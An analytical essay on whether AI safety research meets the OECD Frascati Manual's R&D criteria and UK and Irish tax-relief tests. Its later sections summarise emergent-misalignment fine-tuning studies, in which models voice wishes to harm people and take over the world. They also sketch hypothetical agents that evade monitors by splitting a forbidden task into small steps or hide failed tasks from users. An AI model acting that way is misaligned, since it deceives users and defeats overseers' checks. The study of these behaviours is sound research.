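# The Frascati Manual's research criteria as a definition of AI safety research

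## The Frascati definition of research and the question put to it

The Frascati Manual is the guide that national statistical offices use to measure research and development. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, agreed the first version with national experts in 1963, and the current, seventh edition dates from 2015. Under its central definition, an activity counts as research and experimental development (R&D) only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. Several governments use this definition, or legal tests close to it, to decide which company spending qualifies for an R&D tax credit or deduction.

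AI safety research is work meant to produce knowledge about how to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Companies that build and sell those systems do much of it alongside ordinary product work. A government that wants to subsidise this research must say which spending counts, and the Frascati definition is an obvious place to start, although statisticians wrote it for a different purpose.

### A manual for counting

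According to *Frascati Manual and Evolution in the Collection of Data on Work* (Kuusisto and Flowers, 2024), the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 made Western governments wonder how much research their own economies were doing. Plenty of figures existed, but nobody had compiled them, and countries had no agreed way of treating them. In June 1963, according to the foreword of the *Frascati Manual 2015* (OECD, 2015), the OECD met national experts at a villa in Frascati, Italy. The meeting produced a "Proposed Standard Practice" for surveys of R&D, which became known by the town's name.

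Under the 1963 method, a statistician added up everything that specialised research organisations did, subtracted the part that was not research, and then added research done elsewhere, such as in production units. The first edition used novelty to decide what to subtract, counting work as R&D if it broke new ground rather than followed an established routine. The result was a national total, gross expenditure on R&D, which economists divide by gross domestic product to compare countries' research efforts.

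The manual has since grown from 60 pages to 402, as Kuusisto and Flowers note, but its purpose is the same. The OECD states that the manual's main objective is to provide comparable statistics and a common language, and that advice on policy targets is outside its scope. In paragraph 2.4, in the chapter on definitions, the OECD acknowledges that people also use the manual to interpret data when making policy, but cautions that the chapter focuses on "definitions for measurement purposes".

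That caution matters in practice. Misclassifying one project in a statistical survey of thousands barely changes the national total, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But a tax inspector who makes the same mistake wrongly pays out or withholds money, and claimants have every reason to push for errors in their favor.

The definition is still used well beyond surveys. Since its 2008 revision, the System of National Accounts, the international standard for calculating gross domestic product, has relied on the manual to treat R&D spending as investment. The catalogue entry for the OECD's *Frascati Manual 1963* (1963) describes the definitions as a common language for policy and administration as well as statistics.

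### What counts as R&D

The OECD defines R&D as creative, systematic work that people do "in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to find new applications for what is already known. The stock includes what people know about humanity, culture and society. The definition is based on the purpose of the work ("in order to"), so a project does not have to succeed to count as R&D. It also covers any subject. The 2015 edition gives more space than earlier editions to the social sciences, the humanities and the arts, without changing the definition.

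Three types of activity fall under it.

Basic research is experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn about the foundations of phenomena, without a particular use in view. In AI safety, this could be a study of how a neural network represents many concepts with the same internal units, done to understand networks and with no plan to fix one.

Applied research is also original investigation, but it is done for a specific practical purpose. For example, a team might search a model's internal activity for patterns that indicate a deliberately false answer, hoping to use them to build a lie detector.

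Experimental development uses knowledge from research and practical experience, and produces additional knowledge, to make new products or processes or improve existing ones. Suppose a company tries to build a filter that stops a chatbot from helping with nerve agents but still lets it help with chemistry homework. Such a filter is a safeguard, a technical measure that prevents or limits harmful behaviour or use of a model. The company is doing experimental development if nobody yet knows how to get both results at once and the work adds to knowledge of how to do it.

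Most of the hard cases will be experimental development, because it looks most like building a product. The shared word "development" makes them harder to judge. OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), a draft annex to the manual released for consultation in February, warns that people mistake software development for experimental development when much of it does not qualify. Experimental development needs hypotheses whose truth nobody can know in advance and whose resolution yields new knowledge. Writing code to a specification, however skilfully, need not involve any. The draft also observes that most people whom surveys class as "researchers" in business are running development projects, so most of a company's claims would fall into this category.

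To separate R&D from everything else, the OECD gives five criteria:

- The work is novel if it aims at new findings, which for a company means findings new to the business and not already in use in its industry.
- It is creative if it rests on original ideas or hypotheses that are not obvious, which rules out routine changes to a product.
- It is uncertain if, at the outset, nobody can fix the outcome, or the time and money it will take to get there.
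- It is systematic if someone has planned it and budgeted for it, and keeps records of the process and the result.
- It is transferable or reproducible if other people could use the new knowledge or repeat the work, even when those people are only colleagues in the same firm.

An activity must meet all five criteria to count as R&D. An engineer who stumbles on a prompt that makes a model ignore its safety training may have found something new and surprising, but without a plan, a budget or a record, the work is not R&D.

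The criteria were implicit in earlier editions and in the practice of statistical offices. The 2015 edition was the first to list them, which the OECD now counts among that edition's main innovations. Under the criteria, a routine autopsy to find the cause of death is medical care, but a special investigation of a group of deaths to establish the side effects of a cancer treatment is R&D. The pathologist may use the same instruments in both, and the difference is what people could learn beyond the single case.

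The OECD lets statisticians treat most projects at universities and research institutes as R&D because of where they take place, but statisticians must assess projects in business enterprises against the five criteria. The same safety experiment could therefore count as R&D without examination in a university department but need justification in a company laboratory.

### No new edition, some guidance on machine learning

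The 2015 edition appeared before chatbots and large language models became commercial products, but the OECD's public documents show no revision under way. A 2022 OECD working paper on business surveys mentioned a "potential future revision" or annexes. By February 2025 the OECD had chosen annexes. Its working party of national experts on science and technology indicators did not envisage a wholesale revision "for the time being" and would instead write complementary guidance within the 2015 framework. The OECD's page for the manual still presents the 2015 edition, with that guidance listed beside it.

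The OECD released the final guidance on software on 30 June 2025 and explicitly extended it to machine-learning projects. The guidance was needed because software had become perhaps the largest source of requests for clarification, and because nearly 43 percent of business R&D in the United States in 2021 went to software products or software embedded in other products.

The OECD's draft goes through the stages of a machine-learning project, from planning and data preparation through model engineering and evaluation to deployment and maintenance, and classifies little of the work as research. Practitioners may call designing a model architecture "research", but in most cases the draft treats it as at most an element of experimental development, unless a separate project only studies how models behave. Whether evaluation counts as R&D depends on whether the R&D needs it and on what kind of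 uncertainty it resolves. The presumption against counting an activity as R&D is strongest for monitoring and maintenance.

The draft has no separate heading for safety work. It comes closest in its discussion of the planning stage, where technical questions of robustness count as R&D but legal constraints do not. The OECD also allows there, though only in one clause of a list, that a developer may need "genuine R&D" to anticipate what an application will do to society, which is useful to a safety researcher.

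The draft also leaves open a deeper problem with the manual's requirement that the uncertainty in a software project be scientific or technical. The OECD concedes that this requirement fits poorly with software whose most measurable effects are on social systems. It would leave the issue to a future major update or to a gathering like its Blue Sky Forum, held every ten years to discuss how to measure science and innovation. The fourth forum was due in Paris on 14–16 September 2026. In its announcement, the OECD (2026) promised discussion of new data sources, methods and gaps in the evidence, but did not mention the manual.

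### A tax credit without a definition

In March 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, proposed a tax credit to encourage AI companies to do more safety work. In its two-page memo, *AI Security Tax Incentive*, ARI argues that commercial pressure pulls money towards fast releases and away from safety. The 25 percent credit would apply to "AI security research and responsible development", add to existing R&D incentives and expire after ten years.

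To claim the credit, a company must spend more than it did the year before and publish its findings, except what it must withhold for security. It must also maintain a public Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it assesses and handles the risks of its models. Qualifying work must fall into one of eight areas, which include AI alignment, protection against attack, data privacy, and collaboration between people and AI.

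The memo has no test of whether the work is research. ARI leaves definitions and eligibility rules for the Treasury and the tax service to write, which is normal for a proposal of this length. The list of areas cannot serve as that test. One area is the development of protections against attacks and unauthorised access, which describes a contractor installing a defence from a catalogue as well as it describes a team inventing one nobody has tried. The duty to publish comes closer, since it resembles the Frascati requirement that results be transferable, but a company can also publish the output of a routine test.

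The omission would cost money. A company that spent $100 million on qualifying work last year and $120 million this year would receive a credit of $30 million if the credit applies to the whole sum, or $5 million if it applies only to the increase (the memo also leaves this open). In either case, the company could reach $120 million by moving $20 million of ordinary product testing into its safety accounts, and so meet the spending condition without running any additional experiments.

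The same problem arises with the two OpenAI episodes that ARI cites in the memo. In 2023 the company promised a fifth of its computing power to a "superalignment" team for safety research, then disbanded the team less than a year later. In 2024 it reportedly rushed the safety evaluations of GPT-4o to stay ahead of competitors. GPT-4o was then its flagship and a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence. A research subsidy would clearly cover the superalignment team's work, but whether it would cover the evaluations depends on what they involved. Running a fixed set of tests before a launch may be more urgent than the team's research and still not qualify as R&D.

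### Is it research, and is it safety?

Whoever writes the rules for such a credit must decide whether each project is research or engineering, and whether it is about safety or something else. People easily conflate the two questions, because calling a project "safety research" answers both at once.

Research is usually contrasted with product engineering, which means building, integrating, releasing and maintaining a product by methods already known to work. Connecting a finished model to a bank's customer-service system is product engineering. So is adding a standard content filter to that system, even though the filter is there purely for safety. Safety research is usually contrasted with capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more efficiently. An example is a new training method that lets a model solve harder mathematics problems with the same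 amount of computing. Such work may meet every Frascati criterion and have nothing to do with preventing harm.

So a credit that checked only for safety would pay for the bank's filter, and one that checked only for research would pay for the mathematics. The five criteria help only with the research check. None of them concerns what the new knowledge is for, which suits statisticians, because a national total of R&D has to include work on weapons, vaccines and video games alike. ARI's eight areas are an attempt to define safety. Used together, the list and the criteria would at least address both decisions, and tax authorities already have long experience of deciding what counts as research, though the UK's uses its own legal definition.

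## How tax law turns the definition into a test

To claim research tax relief in the United Kingdom, a company has to show that its work meets a legal definition, not the five Frascati criteria. The government built that definition from accounting practice, regulations and official guidelines. A lot of money depends on the wording. The two main reliefs gave £5.1 billion to nearly 60,000 businesses in 2017–18, according to HM Treasury's consultation paper *R&D Tax Reliefs* (2021).

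### From the statute to the guidelines

Section 1006 of the *Income Tax Act 2007* defines R&D as whatever generally accepted accounting practice treats as R&D. It also lets the Treasury make regulations that add activities to the definition or remove them, so the bodies that set accounting standards don't alone decide which research the state subsidises. Those regulations may refer to guidelines from a government minister.

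Companies pay corporation tax rather than income tax, and their definition, in section 1138 of the Corporation Tax Act 2010, opens with the same accounting test. Regulations under section 1006 modify the company definition too, according to *CIRD81300*, a page of the staff manual of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority.

The current regulations date from 2023. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reported that they give legal effect to guidelines that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) issued on 7 March of that year, for company accounting periods beginning after 31 March. The DSIT Guidelines are therefore law, although they are written like ministry advice, with numbered paragraphs and worked examples about DVD players and weedkiller.

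HMRC's *CIRD81910* reproduces the text of the test, the core of which is three short paragraphs. To involve any R&D, a project must aim for "an advance in science or technology". Within the project, an activity is R&D if it contributes directly to the advance by resolving scientific or technological uncertainty. The only other activities that count are some supporting ones, such as maintaining the researchers' computers.

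Suppose a company sells an AI agent that can browse the web and send email, and wants to build a monitor that stops the agent when it is about to exceed its instructions. The company first has to name the advance, perhaps a way of detecting the agent's intention from the model's internal activity. Then it has to name the uncertainty, for example whether any such detector can catch most violations without constantly interrupting legitimate work. Designing candidate detectors and testing them on recorded runs would count as R&D, and so would recruiting people to do it, as a supporting activity. Designing the customer's control panel and drafting the contract would not, even if the same team did all of this work. HMRC warns its staff that companies often treat a whole product project as R&D when only parts of it qualify.

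The accounting test still applies. It must be possible to account for an activity as R&D, whether or not the company did so in its books. But HMRC prefers to start with the Guidelines because it considers accountancy inadequate on its own.

Even then the company cannot claim for everything it spent. In 2021 the reliefs covered staff, materials and power, some software, payments to clinical trial volunteers and some subcontracting. The next year's draft finance bill added data and cloud computing, according to a House of Lords report, *Research and Development Tax Relief and Expenditure Credit* (2023). Capital spending comes under a separate allowance. Two laboratories running the same safety experiment could therefore receive different relief for the computing if one rented its processors and the other bought them.

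### How much comes from Frascati

British officials have often spoken as if the UK definition and the OECD's were the same. In its 2020 consultation *The scope of qualifying expenditures for R&D Tax Credits*, HM Treasury quoted the Frascati definition, then the UK one, and declined to hear views on "the internationally agreed definition of R&D itself". In January 2020 a minister, Lord Duncan of Springbank, told the House of Lords that the UK was "bound by the Frascati convention", which he described as tilted towards technology and science. Baroness Bull later quoted him in the debate on the Finance Act 2020, while arguing for relief for research in the creative industries.

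The minister's description fits the UK rules better than it fits the manual, which covers any subject. The narrower focus comes from the UK's own guidelines.

The Confederation of British Industry (CBI), an employers' organisation, gave a more accurate account in its evidence for the House of Lords report. It said the UK definition is based on the Frascati one but is narrower, because the guidelines limit relief to science and technology. The CBI could not tell whether the government had chosen this difference or had intended the definitions to match but drafted the UK one differently.

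Accounting standards also link the tax definition to the manual. The Department of Trade and Industry's *Guidelines on the Meaning of Research and Development for Tax Purposes* (2004) named SSAP 13 as the source of the accounting definition. According to ICAEW's *SSAP 13 Accounting for Research and Development*, that standard dates from 1977 and divides R&D into pure research, applied research and development. These categories match the manual's basic research, applied research and experimental development, which statisticians were already using. Together with the CBI's account, the match makes a common origin very likely, though it does not prove that the accountants copied the OECD. The 2023 Guidelines no longer mention SSAP 13, which a newer standard replaced in 2015.

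The OECD first listed the five criteria in 2015, but the UK adopted the main wording of its test in 2004, revising a version from 2000. The UK drafters therefore could not have worked from the list, and any overlap comes from ideas already in circulation.

The overlap is uneven, as a comparison with the Guidelines' text shows.

| Frascati criterion | Nearest counterpart in the DSIT Guidelines | What differs |
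|---|---|---|
| Novel | An advance in overall knowledge or capability in the field (paragraphs 6 and 20) | The comparison is with public knowledge in the field, not with the company's own |
| Creative | No separate requirement. Routine analysis, copying and adaptation do not count as an advance (paragraphs 12 and 22) | The phrase "creative work" occurs only in an example about new uses for existing compounds |
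| Uncertain | Whether something is possible, or how to achieve it, is not readily available or deducible by a competent professional (paragraph 13) | Doubt about the time or money needed is not enough by itself |
| Systematic | A project consists of activities "conducted to a method or plan" (paragraph 19) | The definition does not require a budget or records |
| Transferable and/or reproducible | No requirement. R&D may end when knowledge is "codified" in a usable form (paragraph 34) | It may also end with a working prototype, without any written account of the knowledge |

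The competent professional is an expert in the relevant field, whose knowledge determines how difficult a problem must be to count as uncertain. The manual's criteria do not refer to such an expert.

The Guidelines have no separate rule for creativity, so work that relies on brute force can qualify as R&D. In one of their examples, a company looks for new drugs by running an entirely routine computer program over a set of data, and the search counts because it helps to resolve a scientific uncertainty. By analogy, a safety team could run a standard search program over millions of prompts to find out whether an untested kind of safeguard can be broken. The work could qualify despite its unoriginal method if it resolved a real technological uncertainty about the safeguard.

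The manual and the Guidelines can lead to opposite results on transferability. Suppose engineers spend a year adjusting a filter against dangerous chemistry questions until it works, but none of them writes down which adjustments mattered. Under the manual, the work falls short because the OECD says that results cannot remain solely in the minds of the researchers. Under the Guidelines, the finished prototype is enough to complete the R&D. The company would still have trouble at an inspection because it must keep records to support its claim, but that duty comes from tax administration, not from the definition of research.

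### Mathematics in, social science out

The two definitions differ most in subject matter. The OECD accepts the methods of the social sciences, humanities and arts on the same terms as those of the natural sciences, if they address uncertainty about a project's outcome. Paragraph 15A of the Guidelines defines science as the systematic study of "the nature and behaviour of the physical and material universe" and excludes the arts, humanities and social sciences, including economics. Technology means the practical application of science in this sense, so applying the excluded fields does not count as technology either.

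Under the 2010 wording, which ICAEW prints beside the new one, a mathematical advance counted as science only if it helped to represent the physical universe. Since April 2023, paragraph 15B has treated mathematical advances "in themselves" as science.

Software needs no such special rule. Under the Guidelines, software engineering must meet the same criteria as textile science or nanotechnology, so work on an AI model's behaviour can qualify as technology. But safety researchers also study abstract systems, people and institutions, and whether that work qualifies often depends on paragraph 15.

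A mathematical proof is now the easiest of these cases. Suppose a company's researchers prove that no amount of a certain kind of testing can guarantee how a learning system will behave on new inputs. Before 2023 they would have struggled to claim tax relief for this work, because the theorem describes a class of abstract procedures and not the physical world. They could have called a better algorithm an advance in software, but an impossibility result produces no algorithm. Under paragraph 15B the theorem needs no physical or commercial application, though the researchers still have to show that it is new and that an expert could not readily have deduced it.

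An experiment on persuasion is harder to classify. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reported that AI systems persuaded people better than debate champions did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. If a company ran a similar experiment and claimed tax relief for it, the company could argue that it was measuring a property of its model through the model's effect on people. HMRC could reply that the results are about how people change their minds, which is social science. HMRC would have the better argument if the company only wanted to learn how persuasion works.

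The answer could change if the experiment belonged to a larger project. Suppose the company is developing a training method that makes a model less manipulative without making it less informative, and nobody knows whether this can be done. The experiment would then test a technology, and testing that resolves a technological uncertainty is R&D. It wouldn't matter if psychologists ran the experiment, because HMRC tells its staff to look at the nature of the work, not job titles, and accepts that people from excluded fields can contribute to a qualifying project. Its example is a film studio that simulates how cloth moves. Solving the simulation problem qualifies, but designing the costumes purely for style does not. HMRC adds that the burden of proof grows as a project approaches the boundary, so the company would be wise to record the technological question before recruiting participants.

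A study of oversight rules has the weakest claim. A researcher might compare rules for when a person must approve an AI agent's decisions, to see which rules people follow under time pressure and which they learn to satisfy by clicking "approve" without checking. The study could meet all five Frascati criteria, but its findings concern people and organisations. Attaching the study to a technical project would help it less than it would help the persuasion experiment, because the Guidelines exclude work on the non-technological aspects of a product and the examination of a project's legal aspects. If the company also built software to detect when an agent evades approval, it could claim for the detector but probably not for the study that settled which decisions need approval.

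The House of Lords report quotes complaints about the same division in medicine. ForrestBrown, a tax advisory firm, pointed out that research to improve a rapid COVID-19 test would qualify, but a behavioural study to map the spread of the virus would not. The CBI, the Chartered Institute of Taxation and the government's research funder, UK Research and Innovation, all recommended moving closer to the Frascati definition. DSIT's March 2023 Guidelines added mathematics, as ministers had already announced, but not the social sciences.

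The Treasury's case for the relief gives little support to this exclusion. In 2021 HM Treasury justified R&D reliefs by arguing that innovation creates value the investor cannot capture. A company that discovers which approval rules people actually follow creates such value, because its competitors can adopt the rules for free.

The better argument for excluding the social sciences is that it makes the scheme easier to police. Another witness, Tom Elsbury, warned that admitting them would open the scheme to a wider interpretation than the government might intend. For example, a company that tests which of two messages changes more minds may be studying manipulation or doing market research for an advertisement, and the sample, the statistics and the invoice could look the same in both cases. The Guidelines exclude market research, and an inspector can apply that rule more easily when all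 of social science is excluded too. The drawback for AI safety is that researchers cannot learn everything they need to know about harm by studying the model alone.

### The definition abroad

The CBI called the UK's approach an "oddity" and said that "lots of other countries" used the Frascati definition. HM Treasury conceded that the UK definition was tighter than some competitors', but said that R&D support abroad did not generally cover pure mathematics, the social sciences or the creative industries. The one exception it named was Canada, which allowed claims for mathematical analysis.

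Both can be right, because a country can borrow the manual's account of what research is without borrowing its range of subjects. Ireland has done roughly this. Under Revenue's *Research and Development (R&D) Corporation Tax Credit* (2025), the Irish tax authority's guidance, an activity must meet five conditions:

- It is systematic, investigative or experimental.
- It is in a field of science or technology.
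- It involves basic research, applied research or experimental development.
- It seeks a scientific or technological advancement.
- It involves the resolution of scientific or technological uncertainty.

It is a coincidence that the Irish list and the manual's list of criteria both have five items. The third Irish condition lists the manual's three types of R&D by name, and the first includes one of the manual's criteria, but the last two closely resemble the UK test. Creativity and transferability are also missing from the Irish list. A psychologist's study of approval rules might be a good example of applied research and still fail the second condition.

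For accounting periods beginning in 2024 or later, Ireland gives companies a tax credit of 30 percent of qualifying spending, so a company with €500,000 of such spending receives €150,000. Whether it receives that credit could depend on whether it spent the money on a proof or a behavioural study.

New Zealand's *Taxation (Research and Development Tax Credits) Act 2019* also makes method an express condition, since an activity counts as core R&D only if a company conducts it "using a systematic approach". The UK imposes a similar requirement through its definition of a project, and a High Court judge reinforced it by asking whether software work had resolved uncertainty "on a systematic basis".

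For AI safety, the choice of subjects matters more than these variations in wording. A government that adopted all five criteria word for word but applied them only to science and technology would still exclude the study of oversight rules. Deleting the second sentence of paragraph 15A from the UK test would not be enough to include it, because the first sentence would still define science as the study of the physical universe.

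### Two counts of research

The OECD allows that tax authorities and statisticians may count different things. It notes in the manual's chapter on tax relief that claim forms share several elements with R&D surveys but use their own, often very detailed, categories of spending. It advises governments to calculate the cost of tax relief from tax records rather than company surveys, partly because companies often cannot link the relief they receive to particular research. The relief may depend on a company's profits that year, or arrive years later.

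In 2021 HM Treasury reported that the spending on which companies claimed relief had exceeded the national statistical office's estimate of all business R&D in the UK since 2014, and that the gap was growing. One would expect the opposite, because the UK's tax definition is narrower than the Frascati definition used in surveys. The Treasury raised this while discussing work abroad, which companies could then include in their claims but a survey of UK research leaves out. The survey may also have missed some research, and some companies may have claimed for work that was not R&D. The two totals alone cannot show how much each of these contributed.

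## New and transferable knowledge

To meet the criteria of novelty and transferability, a project must add to a stock of knowledge, and other people must be able to use what it adds. Both criteria therefore depend on whether that stock is the company's, the industry's or the public's. Statisticians and UK tax inspectors use different ones, and the difference matters most when somebody else has already done the research in secret.

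### New to whom

The OECD expects university projects to pursue entirely new advances. A company's findings must be new to the business and not already in use in the industry. The second condition prevents companies from counting catching up with their competitors as R&D. A bank that trains its first chatbot filter may learn a good deal, but the work doesn't qualify because many other companies already know how to train one.

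The OECD also excludes copying, imitation and reverse engineering, because knowledge gained that way is not novel. An engineer who sends thousands of questions to a rival's chatbot to work out how its filter operates learns something the rival's engineers already know. The exclusion should not apply to interpretability research, the study of how neural networks work internally, even though people in the field often call it reverse engineering. A network acquires its internal mechanisms during training, and usually nobody knows what they are until researchers study them.

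Novelty does not require a new product. In one of the OECD's examples, adding lessons from ordinary maintenance to a passenger aircraft's maintenance manual can be R&D if people codify them properly as part of an R&D project. By analogy, a company could claim as R&D the work of turning its operators' scattered reports of misbehaving AI agents into a tested account of how such agents fail, but filing the reports in a database would not be enough.

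Building something in-house does not make it new. In its 2025 draft guidance on software, the OECD notes that organisations may develop their own AI models to avoid depending on outside suppliers, even when equivalent models are available off the shelf. It warns that this spending might not meet the novelty requirement. The same applies to a company that builds its own version of a standard safeguard to avoid depending on a supplier.

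DSIT's *R&D tax relief* (2023), the text of the Guidelines, sets the UK baseline of knowledge as whatever is publicly available in the field, plus whatever a competent professional could readily deduce from it. Routine copying doesn't qualify, even if the result is new to the company's whole trade. But a company can do R&D by repeating work that another keeps as a trade secret, and companies at the cutting edge can all do R&D while working independently on similar things. Work can also qualify when it is public knowledge that somebody has succeeded but not how. That happens often enough in AI, where a developer may announce that its new model resists some kind of attack and withhold the method.

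| What the company does | Under the Frascati Manual | Under the UK Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Reinvents a method that a rival already uses in secret | Doubtful, because the method is in use in the industry | Can qualify |
| Works out a method that a rival has announced but not explained | Doubtful, for the same reason | Can qualify |
| Applies a method that a university has published in full, without trying to improve on it | Does not qualify | Does not qualify |
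| Takes apart a rival's product to copy the method | Does not qualify | Does not qualify if the analysis or copying is routine |

### Three laboratories, one method

Suppose three British laboratories separately develop the same way of detecting when an AI agent hides a failed task from its user. Each spends £2 million, and none publishes anything. The first starts using the method in March. The second has been working on the problem since the previous autumn, and the third starts in April.

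Under the UK rule, all three laboratories can claim if their work meets the rest of the test. The answer is less certain under the Frascati Manual. The first laboratory's work is novel. The second's is too, on the most natural reading, because R&D only has to aim at new findings and nobody was using the method when the project began. The third's may not be novel, because by April a rival is already using what the laboratory hopes to discover.

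This would hardly matter in a statistical survey. Neither the third laboratory nor the statistician knows about the first laboratory's method, so the spending would go into the total. But in a tax system that adopted the manual's wording, an inspector might learn about the method two years later, when the first laboratory's engineers describe it at a conference, and ask the third laboratory to repay its tax relief.

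If three laboratories each spent £2 million on the same discovery, a government offering the 25 percent credit that ARI proposed would pay each £500,000, or £1.5 million in all. This raises the question of whether it should pay for the same discovery three times.

One argument for paying for independent confirmation is that safety results need it more than most. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that AI researchers usually try to show what a system can do, while alignment researchers must show what it can't be made to do. One good demonstration can establish that a model is able to solve an equation, but no number of them can establish that it will never deceive its user, so it helps if different people have tried to find a case where it does.

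Independent checks of alignment research seem to be scarce. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 percent, and Navaie coded the papers alone. The measure also counts against new work, because a paper can seldom cite a replication that others could start only after it was published.

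But the three laboratories have not confirmed one another's findings, because nobody can compare their results. If the third laboratory finds that the method misses half of the hidden failures in its own agents, the first will keep trusting the method.

A better argument for the UK rule is that the alternative would be unworkable. To refuse tax relief because a project repeated another company's secret work, an inspector would have to know about that work. Companies also could not tell when starting a project whether they would receive the relief, so it would do little to encourage research.

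The subsidy does nothing to discourage laboratories from duplicating each other's work. If the first laboratory had published the method in full before the others started, it would have saved them most of £4 million and the government most of £1 million in relief. But it would have received none of that saving, and it would have given up a lead over its competitors. In a general research subsidy, this duplication is probably tolerable in exchange for a rule that inspectors can apply. It is harder to accept in a subsidy meant to make AI systems in general safer, because the engineers who rediscovered the method at the second and third laboratories could have worked on an unsolved problem.

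### When a repeat counts

Repeating research is more useful when it is deliberate and public. The OECD addresses this in one sentence of paragraph 2.16, where it allows that novelty can come from "a project to reproduce an existing result that finds potential discrepancies". It doesn't specify whether the project must find a discrepancy or only look for one.

A recent replication shows why this matters. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further on a narrow set of examples) on computer code with security holes. The model's answers to questions unrelated to code then included statements about wanting to harm people and take over the world, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and extended it to 12 models with publicly available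 parameters.

The researchers trained one version of each of the 12 models on insecure code and another on secure code for comparison. They did this twice, with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of training). They then gave the models 240 unfinished sentences to complete, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and had another AI model score the completions from 0 to 10. They counted a model as showing the effect if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version.

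The result for GPT-4o held up, with misalignment rising on all six sets of tests, including by 23 percentage points on the one for deception. But of the 12 other models, only two showed the effect with both seeds, and three more with one. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the effect usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven training runs that produced the effect, they could have avoided it by stopping early and still kept at least 90 percent of what the model had learned.

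The scoring deserves some caution because a second AI judge agreed only moderately well with the first. But the project as a whole would clearly pass the novelty criterion, because it found a discrepancy with the impression the original study left and a possible remedy.

Suppose a company had run the same experiment but stopped after GPT-4o. If the OECD's sentence requires a discrepancy, the work would not be R&D, only because Betley's team turned out to be right. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the definition, which requires a project to aim at new findings and its outcome to be uncertain at the start. The more sensible reading counts a replication as R&D if there was real doubt about the original result and the design could have exposed an error.

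There was real doubt about the original result. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the original team chose its eight main questions after the fact because they showed interesting behaviour, and these produced misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for a set of 48 questions registered in advance. A company that used new questions and new training runs could therefore have learned something whether or not the result held up. A company that only reran the published code on the same model to reproduce the same figure would have a much weaker claim to new knowledge.

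Paying only for discrepancies would also reward bad replications, because a careless team finds more discrepancies than a careful one. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes Faraday, an AI agent that repeats published experiments. Faraday failed to replicate several results even though its developers were confident that the original researchers had obtained them rigorously and reported them honestly. The developers declined to treat any of Faraday's failures as evidence of fundamental problems in the original work.

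Competent teams can also disagree. Schreiber and Goldstein found a stronger effect in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight open models and thirteen training datasets, reports no clear relationship with size. Both results may be correct, because the models and data differ. An inspector would have to settle a scientific dispute to decide which project had found a "discrepancy".

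It is much easier to claim for confirming one's own result. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found that harmful examples in a model's prompt made it misaligned when they were presented as demonstrations to follow rather than as documents. All the original experiments used the same eight examples, so the researchers repeated the test with ten new sets of eight in each of two subject areas. With examples about finance, 32 percent of the scored answers were misaligned when the examples were presented as demonstrations, and under 1 percent when they were presented as documents. The repeat confirmed the finding and revealed no discrepancy.

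A company could include such a check in its claim as part of the project that produced the result. The OECD treats software similarly, in that routine programming can count if an R&D project needs it, even though it would not be novel alone. A separate company that ran the same check as its only project would have no larger project to include it in. The novelty criterion is therefore easiest to meet when researchers check their own results, which is less valuable than an independent check.

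The UK rule has a similar bias. DSIT does not mention replication, but once a result is public it is part of the field's overall knowledge. A company that repeats the experiment therefore has to show that competent professionals still had reason to doubt the result, while one that unknowingly repeats a rival's secret experiment does not. Deliberate checking would thus be harder to qualify as R&D than accidental duplication, even though only the checking helps other researchers decide whether to trust the result.

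### Failures that leave a record

Neither definition requires success. The OECD explicitly includes projects with negative results, where a hypothesis fails or the company cannot develop the product as it intended. DSIT's examples are a failed attempt to insert a gene and a project that extends a battery's life only marginally. Both count as R&D because the company was seeking an advance.

The requirement of new knowledge suits safety research, where finding out that a protection does not work can matter as much as inventing one. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) made models misaligned by narrow fine-tuning and then tried to reverse the damage. At first, a small number of well-behaved examples seemed to cure a model almost at once, but the lengths of the responses in the training data turned out to explain most of the effect. With the lengths evened out, the models could go through repeated cycles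 of misalignment and recovery. A company that had relied on the quick cure would have had a false sense of security.

A failure adds to the stock of knowledge only if someone writes it down, as the manual requires for any result. For software, the OECD expects a failed project to leave code and performance data that keep others from repeating its errors.

The records may need to include results that the researchers no longer believe. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, describes a software defect that changed the numbers only modestly but reversed the central conclusion. The researchers kept the tables from before and after the repair. They note that if they had deleted the old tables, readers could have taken the new conclusion for a simple change of opinion and never learned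 of the defect. A colleague with both sets of tables can see which conclusion to discard and why.

What researchers learn while making software is harder to transfer than the software itself, especially with neural networks. The OECD remarks that software is by definition transferable and reproducible by its owners, so this criterion may not present much of a challenge, but that reasoning covers only the program. A company can copy the billions of numbers that make up a trained model in an afternoon, and the copy will behave as safely or unsafely as the original. But nobody can tell from those numbers which change in the training made the model more honest. If the aim is to increase knowledge, a usable account of the training matters more than a copy of the file.

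### Findings that stay inside the company

The transferability criterion does not require a company to disclose anything to outsiders. The OECD lists publication and intellectual property rights as ways of showing that results can be transferred, but it assumes that businesses will protect their results by secrecy or other means. It still expects them to record the process and the results for other researchers in the business. Its software draft explicitly states that the criterion does not require a plan for external transfer.

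A hypothetical laboratory discovers that an AI agent can get past a monitoring method by splitting a forbidden task into small enough steps. The laboratory and four other developers all use this method. The researchers planned the study, tested an original hypothesis whose truth they could not know in advance, and wrote a report from which any colleague could repeat the experiments. The company repairs its own monitor and marks the report confidential. The work meets all five criteria even though the other four developers, who don't see the report, keep using the flawed method.

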